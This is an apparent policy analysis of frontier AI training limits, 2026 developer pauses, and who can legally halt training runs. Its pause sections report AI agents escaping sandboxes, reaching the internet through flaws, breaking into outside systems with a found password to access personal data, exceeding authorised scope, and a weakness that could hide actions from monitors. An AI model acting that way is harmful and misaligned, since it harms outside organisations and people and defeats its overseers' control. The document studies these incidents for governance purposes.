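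There is also no agreed unit, so a company could count hours, lines of code or decisions, and choose whichever gave the lowest share. Staff reports are a poor substitute, since those at Anthropic suggested a far larger speed-up than METR found. Another objection, raised in OpenAI's essay, is that AI could cause a sudden change by contributing to research on pretraining methods, one important part of the work, even if people still did almost everything else. Pachocki attributes most of OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, although AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

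Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids measuring the share. A regulator would only need to check computer logs to see when training ended and whether anyone used the model for research during the wait. InfoQ reports that he thinks even Anthropic's 14-day trial prevents the tightest loop, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. But the rule applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so someone must still measure capability or loss to decide when the waiting period starts.

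### Spending

A spending limit is easy to understand, and developers know their budgets in advance. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, used cost alongside compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how the bill began with a threshold of 1e26 FLOP and later added a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million.

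The cost of a training run is less definite than it looks. Heim and Koessler put the price of 1e26 FLOP at about $70 million, assuming an optimistic chip price of $1.80 an hour. At the 30 per cent utilisation in Epoch AI's example, the same run would cost about $167 million. The bill would have covered only the more expensive run, although both could produce the same model. A company that owns its chips has even more control over the figure, because it can choose how quickly to write off their value.

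A spending cap also weakens faster than a compute cap. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same budget would buy 2.7 times as many FLOP after three years. With methods also improving threefold a year, it would buy about 73 times as much effective compute. A cost threshold is better suited to exempting small companies from a rule than to stopping large ones.

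### Combining measures

Since each measure fails differently, most serious proposals use more than one. Their wording determines whether a model must meet every threshold or just one. SB 1047 applied only when a run exceeded both the compute and the cost thresholds. A draft AI law by Chinese scholars, quoted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, refers to models that reach a certain level in compute, parameters "or scale of use".

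Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of falling below each of two thresholds, and the chances are independent. It escapes 36 per cent of the time if a rule covers only models that exceed both thresholds, and 4 per cent of the time if exceeding either is enough. If each threshold also wrongly catches 10 per cent of harmless models, again independently, the "both" rule catches 1 per cent of them and the "either" rule catches 19 per cent. An "either" rule therefore seems right for deciding which models to test, when a false alarm does little harm, but a ban needs stronger evidence. In practice the errors are correlated, because one secret improvement in methods could make a dangerous model look harmless by both compute and cost.

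Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, or with the number of users to identify the most widely used. The number of users is unknown before release, so it can't be used to decide whether to train a model. Combining compute with capability tests is more promising, and loss could help determine when to run the tests. A regulator would use planned FLOP to decide which runs to watch. An unexpectedly low loss during a run would trigger tests of the latest saved copy of the model, and whether training continued would depend on the results. RL would need its own tests, because loss would give no warning during that stage.

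This arrangement would still require someone to judge which test results are dangerous. But to evade the limit, a developer would have to mislead regulators about several things at once. If it secretly improved pretraining so that its FLOP count looked low, the improvement would show up in the loss.

| Measure | Known before training? | Comparable between developers? | Hard to game? | Tied to harm? |
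|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, with an agreed way of counting | Fairly, apart from RL, distillation and compute at use | Loosely, and less as methods improve |
| Effective compute | Roughly | Poorly, because each developer has its own methods | No, if the developer estimates the multiplier | Better than raw compute |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast | Only on the same text, adjusted for tokenizers | Less so once a limit depends on it | Loosely, and blind to RL |
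| Capability tests | No | Yes, with the same tasks, tools and number of attempts | No, if the developer runs them | Most directly |
| AI's share of research | Only for past work | No agreed unit | No | Indirectly, through the speed of progress |
| Spending | Yes | Roughly | No, because accounting choices matter | Very loosely |
| Compute, then loss and capability tests | Only the compute | Yes, with common rules and outside testers | Harder than any one alone | As closely as the tests allow |

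## What happens when one developer stops and others continue

A developer can adopt any of these limits on its own, but its rivals can keep training past them. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work in 2026 with no guarantee that others would do the same.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack, and signs that the next model was dangerous in cyberattacks | RL on models meant for release, and the largest planned RL run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | Hardened research systems, more evidence of alignment |
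| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model strayed beyond its authorised scope in tests | Public release planned for October | Open-ended | Unknown |
| Anthropic, summer | Models broke into outside systems during tests | Some cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL | Several weeks | Unknown |
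| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress |

### OpenAI's pauses

Right after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how engineers then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The company also paused RL for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and postponed its largest planned RL run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

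OpenAI later said that the August pause "did not halt all research". Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that the large run restarted on 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute. Idle chips could have cost more. A system of 100,000 H100s loses about $280 million in value over three months, so switching off every chip for two weeks would waste about $43 million. But OpenAI could use many of its chips for other work. The new monitoring is a lasting expense. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 per cent as much compute as running the monitored agents.

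The September pause was shorter but covered more. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. An Associated Press report carried by Arab News linked the pause to other incidents, in which agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as AI develops.

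OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* cites the company's figure for the length of the pause, which means it began on 20 September, five days before the public heard about it. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws.

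OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access for frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so finding it also helped people outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

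Three days before the restart, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company loses sales, but it can still use the model in its own research, so a rival learns little about whether OpenAI has slowed down.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's summer pause also followed security failures. During cyber tests with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes one model that kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. The model then changed settings and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic suspended some cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk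 reinforcement learning environments.

Some people in the industry credited that pause and OpenAI's in August to a staff letter that both companies had endorsed within hours, according to Fortune (2026). One popular commentator asked the companies to act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events" next time.

The November delay comes closer to that, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. Anthropic is using the time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Moving 100 people for six weeks takes about 11 person-years from other work, which is probably the delay's most definite drawback so far.

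Customers had lost little by the time they heard about it. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, when the new pretraining run should already have been under way or about to start. The company has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. It warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

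### What rivals and investors did

Google kept releasing models after Anthropic disclosed its delay in a share prospectus on 26 October. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. These releases don't show that Google sped up in response, because it must have started training the models before the disclosure. Any response would probably appear in the models of 2027.

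Anthropic likewise released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, before the public knew about it.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on 30 November, 11 days after they began trading. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investor site, puts the gain at about $190 billion. It gives other reasons for the rise, including speculation about strong November revenue and reports of a coming Anthropic announcement on encryption. The index company MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

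Technology shares in general were rising. The Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) lists a 7.4 per cent gain for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and suggests that bargain hunters were buying Anthropic shares after the price fell below the $83 offer price.

A six-week delay may also be too small for investors to care about. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would raise sales by 20 per cent, releasing it six weeks late would lose about $1.6 billion, roughly 0.1 per cent of the company's market value of $1.42 trillion. The price rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution, but it suggests that a company can announce a short delay without investors immediately punishing it. The delay also failed to satisfy many of the people who want slower development. *Anthropic hits pause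 on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally.

### A two-developer example

A pause becomes much more costly if a rival can use it to take a lasting lead. Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or race, and score the possible results like this, with the first developer's score first:

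| | Second developer paces | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First developer races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second developer paces, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the second races, the first gets 1 by racing and nothing by pacing. The first does better by racing in both cases, and the second faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because each developer gains by breaking its promise.

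Now suppose that racing is also dangerous for the racer, and the risk of an accident lowers the lone racer's score from 4 to 2. A developer now prefers to pace if it is sure its rival will too, since 3 is better than 2, but it still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. This is now an assurance problem, in which each developer needs a good reason to believe that the other will pace.

If p is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pacing is therefore better when p is more than one half. If pacing while the rival races is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one third.

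Amodei argues that a company can gain from acting responsibly before others do, because good practices attract staff and rivals then adopt those practices to compete for recruits, which he calls a "Race to the Top". OpenAI did copy Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Amodei also says the effect is stronger for the leading company. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in front encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

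The example also depends on how dangerous the developers think racing is. If an accident reduces the racer's score to zero, racing alone is worth less than pacing together only when the risk is above 25 per cent. If an accident scores −10, a risk of just over 7 per cent is enough. A developer that trusts its own safeguards may still value racing alone at 4, and will race whatever its rival does. A worried rival that knows this will race too. Zuckerberg's confidence that each company can manage its own risks suggests that Meta could be the developer that trusts its safeguards.

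Real developers face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each developer paces until the other races, then races for ever, with the original scores. A developer that breaks the truce gains 1 point once and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better to keep pacing if the chance of another round is at least one third. If the other developer takes two rounds to notice, that chance must be at least about 58 per cent. Secret training runs therefore make a truce harder to sustain. A belief that recursive self-improvement will settle the contest has the same effect, because there would be no later round in which to punish a cheat.

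Anthropic has mostly treated pacing as something developers must do together. An article from Fudan University describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause that relied on coordination among the leading laboratories. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as taking the same view, and notes its claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. The November delay is a small exception, because Anthropic did not wait for other developers to agree.

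Developers have given one another some encouragement. Altman called for common safety standards when he announced the August pause, EdexLive reported. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But supporting an essay requires no sacrifice, so it gives rivals little assurance. Infobae reports that Amodei thinks American competitors would need an antitrust exemption from the government even to discuss limits. The Chinese newspaper Global Times dismissed his plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

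### How long a lead lasts

In the example, the lone pacer scores 0 because it loses its lead. Whether a six-week pause would do that depends on how far apart the developers are. Amodei estimates that American developers are a few months apart and, according to WPXI, that they usually lead Chinese models by six to 12 months at most. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead he estimates over China. These are his own estimates, and short leads make his company's delay look more generous.

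The best evidence that waiting can use up a lead is Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later said this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic could learn from the finished model while withholding it. A company that hasn't started pretraining has no new model to learn from, although it can continue smaller experiments. If those maintain half its usual rate of progress, a six-week delay sets it back by only three weeks.

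METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. At that pace, a one-week delay loses about as much progress as a two-week delay did before. Public rankings leave out unreleased models, so they can't show how much of a developer's lead remains.

Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei says, especially if Chinese developers had to advance the frontier themselves. Copying a proven method is easier than finding the next one, so a follower might slow down soon after the leader stopped. Trump claims that the United States is ahead "by a lot" and gives this as a reason not to slow down. If he is right about the lead, a short pause would be less risky for the country.

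Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are also behind. In September, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro on Artificial Analysis' general index and presented it as the best open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The gap of about 12 points doesn't directly show how many months behind open-weight models are. If a closed developer pauses, people can still fine-tune models they have already downloaded.

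On any of these estimates, Anthropic could therefore probably delay for six weeks without losing its lead. Several consecutive delays could lose it that lead if its American rivals kept going. The company is spending part of the delay protecting its weights, which could preserve its lead, since a competitor that stole them would catch up almost immediately.

### Safety work or later dates

OpenAI's August pause evidently left gaps in its controls. The company wrote on 18 August that it had added controls to isolate risky workloads from the internet, but a research model got online in September. The evidence for the September pause is stronger, because the agents' escapes revealed specific flaws and OpenAI says it repaired them before training resumed. It could have searched for the flaws while training continued, but agents in training might have exploited them before OpenAI found them.

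The benefits of Anthropic's delay so far are harder to judge. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but that total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei also says the number is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry, so Anthropic might have found many of the issues without postponing the run.

The postponed model could turn out stronger than the one originally planned. If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, the company will have 17 per cent more after six weeks. If its methods also improve threefold a year, its effective compute will be about a third higher. Starting later with more chips and better methods would then make up for part of the delay.

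To find out what a pause added, an outsider would need the company's plans for the training run and safety work from before the pause. If Anthropic had always intended to build more secure computing clusters by January, the pause wasn't the reason it built them. The pause would still have put the safeguards in place before the run instead of halfway through it, as supporters of a conditional rule want. Staff and computing records could show whether the extra people and chips stayed on safety work afterward.

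Running the same security test before and after a pause would be even more useful. Suppose AI agents escape from a sandbox in 6 of 100 attempts before the pause and in 1 of 100 afterwards. Given seven escapes in total, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about 6 per cent of the time. A fall from 60 to 10 in 1,000 independent attempts would leave little doubt. The testers should use the same agents both times, because newer ones might be better at escaping, which could hide a real improvement in the defences.

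Counting incidents is less reliable because the number also rises when a company runs more agents or searches its records more carefully. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it found those cases in a broad review that began after the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators could compare incidents with the amount of agent activity and check whether the rate fell after each pause, provided the companies let them publish the results.

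## Who can stop a training run today

In every training pause of 2026, the company training the model made the decision. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Governments have also intervened, but against finished models. Nearly all the legal powers described below apply when a developer releases a model, so a company barred from selling a model can usually keep training it and using it in-house.

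### OpenAI

A chief executive can tell the engineers to stop a training run, but it is less clear who could stop a run that the chief executive wants to continue.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous abilities and recommends safeguards. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, handles this for the board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. The agreement doesn't mention halting a training run, which the board would have to order through its general authority over the executives.

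OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations, is also clearest about release. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This suggests that someone could refuse approval for further training, but the framework doesn't specify who, or what would follow a refusal. For models sold in Europe, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks.

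Formal authority to stop a training run may not be enough in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the authority to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. A board that ordered a training run to stop against the wishes of the executives, staff and main investor could expect similar resistance, although the OpenAI dispute wasn't about a particular run.

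### Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to protect Anthropic's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. The trust doesn't run the company and can't stop a training run itself. To force a halt, it would need directors willing to overrule Dario Amodei. No such case has become public. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, who thinks agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic delay the release of Mythos. He adds that they felt ahead of their competitors at the time.

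The trust can be dissolved if all seven founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), a special class of shares gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes. Unless the trust's rules count votes separately by class, the founders could dissolve it without any other shareholder's support, but any one founder could prevent this by refusing to agree.

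Outside investors can't outvote the founders either, even after Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026, but the company now has a share price that reacts to its safety decisions every day. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that investors will press the company if caution hurts profits, and that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over safety. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion in shares, an average of $44 million each, or roughly $17 million for the others if the total includes at least $20 billion for each founder. At the listing, Amodei promised to pace training, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe".

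The listing may also have helped shareholders who want more caution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who fail to do this, but only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two per cent of Anthropic would be about $28 billion at its market value of $1.42 trillion. A modest fund can now bring a case that previously needed one of the largest investors. The fund would probably lose, because the law protects any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could make. Another fund could also sue on the ground that the directors had been too cautious.

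### Google DeepMind and the companies with one owner

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company submits its response plans to councils for approval once a model nears a dangerous level of ability. The 2025 version names the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, all made up of people inside the company. A council could refuse to approve a plan, but it has no independent legal standing, and Google's management could overrule or replace it.

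Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, so neither other shareholders nor directors who want to keep their seats can easily stop a run he supports. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### Suppliers, power companies and staff

A cloud company could end a training run by switching off the machines, although its contract may forbid this and it would lose a very large customer. Chip makers can refuse or delay the next order, but they have less influence over a run already under way because the developer or its cloud provider has the chips. Planning authorities also affect future runs. In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A developer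 refused permission in one county can build in another, so these measures mostly delay construction.

Electricity companies have a more immediate power in Texas. Under a 2025 state law, large new users of electricity must be able to cut their consumption when the grid operator has to ration power. Such an order could interrupt training for some hours, after which the developer would restart from the last saved copy of the model. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, and the operator may not use it to stop training because it objects to a model.

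Employees have no vote on training, but frontier developers need them, and employees know what is happening inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff of AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. Some chief executives also signed. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have the government track self-improvement but not limit it.

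### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties:

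- Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code.
- Under Article 93, it may tell a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine of 3 per cent would be about $2.1 billion for a company with OpenAI's reported revenue of $70 billion a year. But these powers cover only the European market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company that sold nothing in Europe could keep training in Texas. No fine or order restricting a model under these articles had been made public by early December 2026.

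The code of practice that accompanies the act goes a little further, because developers that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. The developer still makes that judgement, though the Commission can now ask for the evidence behind it. A company that wanted to keep selling in Europe might well stop training if the Commission rejected its evidence. This is probably the strongest indirect pressure any Western regulator can now apply.

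### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 1e26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of such risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

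SB 53 doesn't let California stop a training run, but the state can sue a developer that keeps training when its own published plan says it will halt. The penalty is small compared with the $70 million to $167 million that 1e26 FLOP costs on the earlier estimates. A developer can also drop a commitment to halt by rewriting its plan, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

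New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025), the version that passed the legislature would have banned the release, but not the training, of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and may face penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

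Illinois's SB 315 passed shortly before June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), and OpenAI has supported all three laws. SB 315 also places safety duties on frontier developers, but there is no sign that it lets the state halt training. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a federal draft published in June might override all three.

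### How Washington blocked two models

The federal government has gone further than any of these laws, without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to issue an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The shutdown began on 12 June and access returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* In between, the government let a small group of companies that defend computer networks and infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* reports (O'Brien, 2026).

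The White House took a different approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners. OpenAI agreed. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). In July, a White House official denied that the White House gives approvals, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order, because its main rival had just lost two products for nearly three weeks.

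Neither intervention stopped training. Export controls could in theory come closer to stopping it, because US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. If officials applied that rule to a model still in training, its developer might have to take many of its researchers off the project. Such an order would very likely end up in court. Brad Carson, who leads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told Gold that the government's conduct was already "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

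President Trump also signed an order in June that lets the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release if the developer volunteers. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

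### Chips for Chinese developers

The Commerce Department has clearer power over training abroad because it decides which advanced chips American companies may sell to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. If all were as fast as an H100 and ran at 30 per cent of top speed, they could match Grok 4's training compute in about three weeks. None had been shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200 chips to China.

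On 16 November, the department also issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A Chinese company training a model on such chips could lose access to them mid-run. This is the closest American law comes to a power to halt a training run, although the rule applies based on who is using the chips, regardless of how dangerous the model is. No report has identified a run that ended because of the rule.

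### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems are fixed.

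Under the accord, companies are supposed to monitor what a model can do and how it behaves while they train it. But the accord is voluntary and gives nobody the right to stop a run. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. An auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the board committee, which could decide whether to fix it.

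So far the accord has mainly produced a timetable. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to hold a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is following this up and has until 1 February, 120 days from 4 October, to report to the president. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants the government to be a "cop on the beat" and may require companies to report incidents, but he also wants to avoid holding developers back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

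### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Earlier bills mostly dealt with releasing models or with models already in use. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit models trained with more than 1e26 operations for government testing before deployment (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. The office of Rep. Lieu, one of the act's sponsors, complained that the Commerce Department had needed to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

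*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals now under discussion. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
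| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government sets safety standards and can limit growth in capabilities or in what goes into development |

Only the SAFE draft would clearly cover training. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which would presumably include compute. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

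The draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to issue halting orders, but most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every four months, it would be about 23 times as great by then.

Anthropic's draft bill, which it showed to lawmakers in October, is much narrower. Only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Every other department would be barred from suspending a model's "development, deployment, or internal use". That would protect Anthropic from another improvised shutdown, but the draft is hard to reconcile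 with the law Amodei asked for six weeks later, which would block training past certain capability levels well before any disaster was imminent.

OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law that would require testing by CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline.

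It seems uncertain whether any strong bill will pass. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The SAFE draft has one Republican backer so far.

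### China

Chinese developers need the state's consent before they offer a model to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the filing works as a licence, because regulators test the model and can refuse it. They had accepted 346 services by March 2025. Some providers also need an ordinary internet business licence. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

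The 2023 rules don't apply to a company that trains a model without offering it to the public in China. The regulator's formal powers are therefore much like the European Commission's, but the Chinese government has far more influence than those powers give it, since it funds data centres, can call in executives and has little to fear from the courts. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. The government could almost certainly stop a training run at a Chinese company too, but no such case is publicly known.

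### Limits on training data

Laws about data have affected training more directly than laws about AI safety have. Under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy authority can ban a company from processing personal data, including to train a model. In July 2024, Brazil's privacy authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' data, then lifted the order after about two months. In August 2024, Ireland's authority took X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using the posts in question.

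These cases stopped companies from training on particular data but left them free to train on everything else. Authorities can also act after training ends. The EU's privacy regulators agreed in December 2024 that they may order a developer to delete a model it trained unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission had already done this on a small scale in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms built from its users' pictures.

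So far, copyright law has mostly made AI companies pay for data. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. The settlement equals about eight days of the company's revenue at its recent rate of $17 billion a quarter.

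Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same court found for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the authors suing it had offered poor evidence of damage to their sales. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful. In November 2025, a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

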